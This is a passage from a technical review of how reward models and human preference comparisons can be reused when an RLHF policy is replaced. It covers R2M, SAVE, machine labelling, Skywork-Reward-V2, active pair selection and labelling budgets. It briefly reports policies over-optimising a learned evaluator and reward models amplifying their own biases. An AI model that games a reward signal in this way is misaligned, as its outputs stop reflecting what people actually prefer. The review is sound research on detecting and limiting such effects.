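The largest model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value function. The others were trained with PPO. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, two corrections raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. The corrections added about 19% to the running time.

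Most of the improvement seems to come from the new KL reference. In a single run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with one correction reached 68.6%. The 1.1-point difference between the last two could easily be chance, since repeated runs of the same method differed by more. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

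A small demonstration gives clearer evidence for the weights themselves. Each "answer" was a point on a plane, the reward model had only four hidden units, and the researchers did not flatten the weights. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible one, while ordinary PPO stalled.

Importance weighting also can't teach the reward model about an answer unlike any in the old comparisons, such as Gao and colleagues' tornado answer to the riddle. And it requires the old policy's probability for every answer. A team that kept its SFT model can compute those probabilities, but HelpSteer3-Preference contains answers from 17 models, some of which may no longer be available.

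### Adding the policy's hidden representations

A reward model normally scores an answer from its text alone. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that also gives the reward model the policy's hidden representations of that text. These representations change as the policy trains, so they provide up-to-date information about it.

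A small attention module starts from the reward model's own representation of the answer, $h$. It picks out relevant parts of the policy's representations and combines them into a second vector, $\hat{h}$. The scalar head scores a mixture of the two:

$$h_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega)\,\hat{h} + \omega\, h$$

The weight $\omega$ starts close to 1, so the reward model at first scores answers almost as before. The weight then falls gradually to a set minimum.

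The training labels come from the reward model's own scores. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring answer is labelled as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected in a new comparison. Training combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a term that spreads out the scores of the answers to each prompt. It updates only the attention module and the scalar head, which keeps the extra computation small.

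The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for policies trained with GRPO and different versions of the reward model.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Further trained on UltraFeedback comparisons | 22.9% | 31.5% |
| Updated on its own labels, without policy representations | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% |

The third row is the most useful baseline because, like R2M, it relies on the reward model's own labels. R2M's lead over it suggests that the policy's representations help. A similar experiment with Llama 3 supports this. The real representations raised the win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%, while replacing them with random noise lowered it to 25.4%.

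R2M's attention module learns to use one policy's representations, which differ in meaning and often in size from another's. To reuse the reward model with a new policy, a team would have to retrain the module, though it wouldn't need new human labels.

### Learning from better and worse than expected

SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also uses the reward model's own scores, but it produces an ordinary reward model that needs only text. SAVE adds a second output, the value head, which predicts the average score $V(x)$ of the policy's answers to a prompt. An answer counts as good if it scores above this prediction and bad if it scores below.

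Suppose the predicted average is 0.5 and four answers score 1.9, 0.6, 0.4 and −1.0. The two middle answers are too close to 0.5 for a reliable label, so SAVE drops them early in training and admits such cases later. It then adjusts the reward model to raise the good answers ($Y^+$) further above the prediction and push the bad ones ($Y^-$) further below it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y \in Y^+} \log \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)} + \sum_{y' \in Y^+} e^{r(x,y')}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)} + \sum_{y \in Y^-} e^{r(x,y)}}$$

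If all the remaining answers fall on the same side of the prediction, SAVE skips the prompt. The value head then updates to match the new average score, and the policy trains on the new rewards.

The next table shows a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, depending on which policy wrote the answers.

| Training of the reward model | Qwen2.5 3B answers | Qwen3 4B answers |
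|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More UltraFeedback comparisons | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Group average instead of value head | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a fixed policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The UltraFeedback row doesn't depend on either policy, so its figure is the same in both columns. SAVE's lead over that baseline is only 0.3 to 0.9 points, and 0 to 0.4 points with other reinforcement learning algorithms. The gains may be real, but they are small enough to depend on the details of training.

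The large drop in the fourth row shows how easily this kind of training can go wrong. One likely reason is that comparing answers with their group average always marks some as good and others as bad, even when all of them are equally good. A learned prediction can instead fall below every score in the group, and the method then skips the prompt.

SAVE did somewhat better when used to train policies. Wang and colleagues used the improved reward model to train a fresh copy of Qwen3 4B, which reached a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 51.7% when trained with the original reward model. They also tested R2M on the same policy and got 52.0%, a smaller gain than its developers had found with other models.

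### Can a reward model correct its own mistakes?

Labels from a reward model's own scores will repeat its errors. If the model overrates headings, the highest-scoring answer in a group will often be the one with the most headings, and training on labels that prefer that answer makes the model overrate headings even more. Wang and colleagues object similarly to pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, because the loss forces their scores apart even when both are correct.

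Huang and colleagues reply that if two answers are equally good and their scores contain only independent noise, the term that spreads out the scores has no effect on average. But a preference for headings pushes scores in the same direction every time, so it doesn't cancel out. SAVE's filter has a similar weakness. It removes answers whose scores are close to the prediction, but a badly overrated answer scores far above the prediction and stays in.

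Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that, under certain assumptions, training the policy tends to produce answers that expose the reward model's weaknesses, and that the reward model then lowers its loss on those answers. However, this loss measures agreement with labels that the reward model itself generated, so it can fall without the reward model agreeing better with people.

The stronger reply is that accuracy improved on benchmarks whose labels came from other sources. R2M raised accuracy on UltraFeedback's test set from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, which would be unlikely if it only amplified old errors. On the benchmark most relevant to SAVE, which is made from Arena votes, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.5% with answers from Qwen2.5 and rose to 68.6% with answers from Qwen3. Neither project used human judges.

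Labels can also come from agreement among the policy's own answers. A method called Reward Learning on Policy takes ten answers to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. Ackermann and colleagues built their own version and found that it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests, perhaps because a policy's most common answer can be wrong.

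### Labels from another language model

A separate language model may notice errors that the reward model misses. Using a language model in place of human labellers is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) is an early paper on it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that in initial studies, RLAIF did about as well as or better than human feedback on benchmarks, at a much lower cost.

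Banerjee and colleagues estimate that machine labels cost up to two cents each, so 10,000 would cost at most \$200. The same number of human labels would cost \$6,700 at the price in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

The usual objection is that the reward model then learns the judge's errors. Le and colleagues found that models trained on a smaller model's labels often outperformed that model, though they fell short of models trained on the original labels. Wang and colleagues' stronger claim, that the judge's ability sets an upper limit on the reward model's, is therefore too strict.

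### Skywork-Reward-V2: people first, then scale

Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on what machine labels can and can't do. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of which already had machine labels, and used people and language models to decide which to trust.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million comparisons. People carefully checked some of them, using search engines and other tools. The researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then searched the unchecked data for comparisons similar to those it had got wrong or was unsure about. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice, the number of similar comparisons they retrieved was

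$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A probability of 0.6 led to four new comparisons and 0.9 to only one, which concentrated machine labelling where the reward model was weakest. Several language models labelled the retrieved comparisons, using prompts that included similar human-checked examples.

The second stage involved no human annotators. If the reward model from the first stage agreed with a comparison's existing label, the comparison could stay unchanged. Otherwise, language models judged it again. The researchers also filtered the comparisons with a separate reward model trained only on the human-checked ones. They kept 26 million comparisons.

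An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it chose the better answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the model that led the original tests.

This result depended on more than the amount of data. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. In another test, filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points over using their unaided labels.

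In a further experiment, much of the benefit of human labelling came from careful checking rather than from human judgement alone. Labellers who had only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. A language model with the same tools might provide some of this benefit too, and the language models available as judges in 2025 were weaker than today's.

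R2M and SAVE both started from reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Their results show that a reward model built with a lot of human checking can improve a little without more of it, but not that the original checking was unnecessary.

### What was the human label for?

Even an accurate machine label may be a poor substitute for a human one, depending on why the developer wanted human labels. Coyne describes three roles for labellers, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

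When labelling is an extension of the designers' judgement, labellers apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. The InstructGPT team described its work this way, and it chose labellers partly for their agreement with the researchers. A language model can replace the labellers if it agrees with the designers as often as they did. The designers can check this by labelling a sample themselves, and they can overrule the model when they disagree with it, as they could a human labeller.

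Labels can also be evidence about facts, such as whether a proof is valid. For these labels, only accuracy matters, and a strong language model may be more accurate than most people. But accuracy varies widely between models. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, Liu and colleagues list scores of 86.2% for o3-mini at its highest setting and 59.8% for GPT-4o.

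Other labels are evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether Indonesian users want guidance on making kava tea or a refusal. A language model can predict this from its training, but the developer can't know whether the prediction is right without asking some members of that community. Coyne adds that developers should record how opinion divides, not just the majority's choice. A judge that returns a single verdict omits that division.

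If labellers have authority, their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares labellers to a "mini-legislature", a representative group whose decisions give developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree. On this view, a machine label can't replace a human one, however accurately it predicts what people would have chosen, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. People can still exercise authority without labelling each answer. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles and a language model applies them to individual answers.

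Developers often don't make clear which role they want labellers to play. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without telling labellers whose standard to apply. Some labellers may have tried to follow company policy and others their own judgement. A team that wants to replace such labels may therefore not know what the machine should reproduce.

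The same distinction affects how far a team may alter old human labels. Liu and colleagues improved their results further by reversing the preferences in many comparisons that their checks had rejected. Reversing a label makes sense if it was a mistaken report of a fact, but if it was someone's vote, reversing it overrules that person. Importance weighting leaves every choice unchanged, but in the example about the sky it counts one comparison 16 times as much as another. That is reasonable if the labels are evidence. If the labellers were supposed to have an equal say, the developer would need to explain why some of them have more influence because of the new policy's outputs.

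## How few new comparisons are enough?

A team that still needs human labels for a new policy can save money by choosing which pairs of answers people label. Answers are easy to generate, so there are always far more pairs than anyone can label. In active learning, a program picks the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most, retrains the model on those labels, and then picks more pairs.

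### Why near-ties are informative

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two true scores. Let $y$ be 1 if the labeller picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $\Delta$ is $y-p$, and the average of its square is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one label reveals about the gap:

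$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

Two independent labellers disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice the information.

| Score gap | Better answer wins | Information per label | Two labellers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 4% |

The pairs most informative to a reward model about score gaps are therefore also the ones people disagree on most. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If the population is evenly split, two careful labellers will disagree half the time.

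Near-ties are worth labelling because the reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so these labels can also improve its scores for other answers. They are an inefficient way to learn only which of the two tied answers is better. Establishing the order with 95% confidence takes roughly $3.84/(p(1-p)\Delta^2)$ labels, which is about 9 for a gap of 2 but almost 400 for a gap of 0.2, and getting the order of a near-tie wrong does little harm.

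That benefit depends on how much the backbone's hidden representations of the two answers differ. If $z$ is the difference, a label's information about the scalar head is $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. Two answers that differ only by a comma are nearly tied, but $z$ is almost zero, so the label gives almost no information about the head.

### Which pair to label next

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that combines closeness to a tie with uncertainty. For each pair, the program estimates the score gap and a margin of error, then subtracts the size of the gap from the margin. It sends the pair with the largest result to a labeller. The following numbers are invented:

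| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Zhao and Jun's rule picks B. A rule based only on uncertainty would pick A, although its gap is almost certainly positive, and one based only on near-ties would pick C, whose gap the model already estimates fairly precisely.

They show how much this can matter in a simple case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. The uncertainty rule spreads labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$. With the combined rule, the total grows as $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

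Real comparisons are related to one another, so this case exaggerates the benefit. Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on Anthropic's public comparisons, training only a scalar head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They revealed the existing labels in batches of 50 and compared the rule with random selection and four other methods. The combined rule consistently produced the highest accuracy on held-out pairs, but they present the results as curves and don't state how many labels it saved.

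The trained reward models then picked the best of eight answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model unrelated to those in the comparisons. Two other reward models judged the picks. The combined rule did better than all five alternatives on average, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

A test on synthetic data shows the risk of choosing only near-ties. Of 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties with small, similar representations, and a method that always chose the closest pair used most of its labels on them. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection. By the information formula, a label on a typical easy pair carried nearly 40 times as much information as one on a near-tie.

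### Savings in simulations

The largest published savings come from experiments without human labellers. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, gave 100 items hidden values and simulated noisy comparisons between them. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, mostly pairs items of similar estimated value, as a Swiss chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. After each round, it chooses pairs with high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model given random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, a saving of about 86%.

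A set of 100 items has only 4,950 different pairs, so the random method compared each pair more than three times on average. Swiss InfoGain estimates a value for each item in a fixed list, but a reward model has to score new answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the same selection method would help a reward model do this.

*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT in place of human experts. A Llama 2 7B policy answered up to 16,800 prompts, four times each, and GPT graded a small share of the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers trained an evaluator on these grades, used it to score the remaining answers, and then trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. An evaluator trained on 1,700 grades could usefully label about nine times as many pairs. The policy gained more than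 a percentage point on two tests, compared with less than 0.1 points when the researchers trained it directly on GPT's grades.

The team also compared choosing prompts at random with a method that spreads them as widely as possible across the model's representations. The table gives the change in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| GPT grades bought | AlpacaEval, random | AlpacaEval, spread out | MMLU, random | MMLU, spread out |
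|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +1.20 | +1.54 |

Spreading out the prompts helped a little on MMLU and made no clear difference on AlpacaEval, where results varied by about half a point between runs. Most of the saving came simply from training an evaluator. Using 4,800 grades instead of 1,700 didn't improve AlpacaEval results either, and Chen and colleagues suspect the policy began to over-optimise the evaluator.

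### The case for clear-cut pairs

Other work recommends comparing answers with a large predicted difference in quality, rather than near-ties. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and tested nine ways of choosing two answers for a language model to compare. Their two new methods, which look for pairs with a large predicted difference, did about as well as fixed selection methods or better with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, for both reward models and policies.

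The two recommendations suit different conditions. Zhao and Jun trained a small head on fixed representations and wanted the order of every pair. Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, which benefits from a good chosen answer. Labels on clear-cut pairs also contain fewer mistakes. Their methods favour answers whose quality is still uncertain, so the labels add to what the reward model can already predict. Their 30 models differed widely in ability. Large differences between answers are rarer when one policy writes both, so a team replacing its policy has fewer clear-cut pairs to choose from.

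Selection can also happen while the policy trains. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a Gemma policy as each batch of choices arrived, and used the reward model's uncertainty to pick pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the performance of ordinary RLHF using 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels. The measured tenfold saving comes from the whole system, including changes to how the policy trains, so the share due to better selection is unknown.

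Human labelling makes frequent updates difficult. Choosing 5,000 pairs in batches of 50 takes 100 rounds, but a vendor that delivers weekly for six weeks allows only about six. Larger batches need a rule to avoid choosing many similar pairs. A team can also try to learn more from each label. *ResponseRank* trains on how strong a preference is as well as which response was preferred. It uses the MultiPref dataset, which records whether each preference was clear or slight and how long the labeller took.

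### Dividing the pairs between people and AI judges

*Hybrid Preferences* (2024) trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and machine labels. It then sends each pair of responses to a person or a language model according to the mixture with the best predicted performance.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project also divided the labelling between people and language models. Liu and colleagues gave the language models nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators. For the most complex tasks, they later added judges that could search the web.

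Suppose a team has 5,000 pairs and two AI judges agree on 80% of them. Accepting those 4,000 verdicts at two cents each costs \$80, and sending the other 1,000 pairs to people at \$20 each costs \$20,000. But both judges may be wrong in the same way, and no person would see those pairs. Having people check a random 200 of the accepted pairs would add \$4,000. If people agreed with the judges on 90% of these, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

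### How an imperfect reward model can save comparisons

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of reusing old reward models in online RLHF, where people keep comparing new answers as the policy trains. In the theory, the developer has one or more old reward models of unknown quality and uses them only to help decide which answers people compare. People still provide every label, so a bad reward model can waste labels but can't make them wrong.

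The theory depends on a measure called coverage. If $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy under people's true preferences and $\pi$ is the policy that writes answers for comparison, then

$$\text{Cov} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the best policy gives the Rayleigh answer about the sky 80% of the time and the vague one 20% of the time. A policy that gives them 60% and 40% of the time has a coverage value of about 1.2, close to the ideal of 1. A policy that gives the Rayleigh answer only 1% of the time has a value of about 64, and people comparing its answers would hardly ever see the one the best policy usually gives.

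Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, so coverage is impossible to calculate directly. The key result is that a policy's overall quality limits how bad its coverage can be:

$$\text{Cov} \le 1 + \kappa\, \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on $\beta$ and the range of rewards. A policy that scores nearly as well as the best one must therefore also give the answers that the best one gives. Without the KL penalty this would not hold, because a policy could do almost as well by always giving one nearly perfect answer, and its comparisons would give no information about other answers.

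The developer should therefore collect comparisons using the best policy available, which may be one trained on an old reward model. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in $J$ between the best possible policy and the one an old reward model produces. A single old reward model helps most during roughly the first $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons, so halving $\Delta$ quadruples that number. After that, a policy trained on the new comparisons is the better one to use.

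Several safeguards limit the damage from a bad reward model:

- The algorithm tries each old reward model's policy and stops using it once human choices show that another does better. The cost of finding this out is proportional to $1/\Delta$ at most, so a very bad reward model wastes fewer labels than a mediocre one.
- A fixed share of the comparisons always comes from ordinary online learning, which ignores the old reward models.
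- The algorithm keeps training a policy on all the human comparisons so far and switches to it when it looks better than the alternatives.

The guarantees assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards have a known range, and that the set of policies the algorithm can learn includes the best one. They also assume that people keep providing new comparisons throughout training. The constants are too large to use for planning a labelling budget. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, $\kappa$ is on the order of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

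Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version that compares policies by win rate. They trained an 80-million-parameter T5 model to summarise news articles over three rounds of 10,000 prompts each, using a reward model based on Llama 3 8B in place of human labellers. The four sources of guidance were two measures of similarity to human-written summaries and two larger T5 models.

After the third round, the resulting policy won 54.0% of comparisons with one trained by DPO without any old source. With two related training methods, it won 55.3% and 52.2%. It did about as well as a policy that used the best source from the start, even though the algorithm started without information about which source was best. By the third round, the algorithm had largely stopped using the old sources, as the theory predicts. The policies trained with and without old sources had the same number of labels, so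 the experiment shows that old sources can somewhat improve the summaries, but it doesn't show that they reduce the number of labels needed. None of the sources was a reward model trained on comparisons of an earlier policy's answers.

### One replacement, three budgets

In a hypothetical case, a company replaces its policy and already has 50,000 comparisons of the old policy's answers and the reward model trained on them. Each new usable comparison costs \$20.

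| Plan | New comparisons | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 50,000 | \$1,000,000 | – |
| Audit, then label chosen pairs | 900 + 5,000 | \$118,000 | 88% |
| Audit only | 900 | \$18,000 | 98% |

The percentages are the same at any price, provided every comparison costs the same. Near-ties may cost more per usable comparison, because labellers call more of them ties. If half of the chosen pairs were unusable, each usable one would cost about \$30 and the middle plan would cost \$168,000, still far less than starting again.

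The saving depends much more on how useful the old comparisons are for judging the new policy's answers. Suppose each old comparison is worth a fraction $v$ of a random new one, each chosen comparison is worth $s$ random ones, and the values simply add up. To match 50,000 random new comparisons, the company needs

$$N = \frac{50{,}000\,(1-v)}{s}$$

| Value of an old comparison, $v$ | Value of a chosen comparison, $s$ | New comparisons, $N$ | Cost including audit |
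|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 5,000 | \$118,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5,000 | \$118,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25,000 | \$518,000 |
| 0 | 6 | 8,333 | \$185,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 50,000 | \$1,018,000 |

If the old comparisons keep 90% of their value, the middle plan works even if choosing pairs carefully doesn't help. If they keep half, each carefully chosen comparison has to be as useful as five ordinary ones. The sixfold and tenfold savings in the experiments above make that conceivable, but neither experiment involved replacing a policy while keeping its old human comparisons.

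The value of $v$ probably varies widely. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest a value near 1 when every round restarts from the same SFT model. It could be much lower when a new policy comes from another model family and answers a different kind of question.

No team seems to have published how much human labelling reuse saves when one model actually replaces another. Measuring this would require training the new policy with and without reuse, then counting the human comparisons each approach needed to reach the same quality. Bai and colleagues' weekly updates show how many new comparisons they collected, but not whether fewer would have been enough.

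The 50,000 comparisons in the first plan are also an assumption. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the largest possible gain with 5,000 relevant comparisons is 89% of that with 50,000, as long as the KL limit isn't the constraint. If the company could have started again with 10,000 comparisons for \$200,000, the middle plan would save only 41%.

An audit alone is enough only if the old reward model passes and then also works in training. The failed PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* show that passing doesn't guarantee this. Auditing first is still sensible. If the old reward model has a 50% chance of passing, and 5,000 chosen comparisons would fix a failure, the expected labelling cost is \$68,000.

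The company should keep the 900 audit pairs out of training. It can then buy the chosen comparisons 1,000 at a time, for \$20,000 a batch, and retest the reward model on the audit pairs after each batch. An audit of this size won't detect improvements of less than about 3 points, so one batch without a visible gain isn't enough reason to stop.
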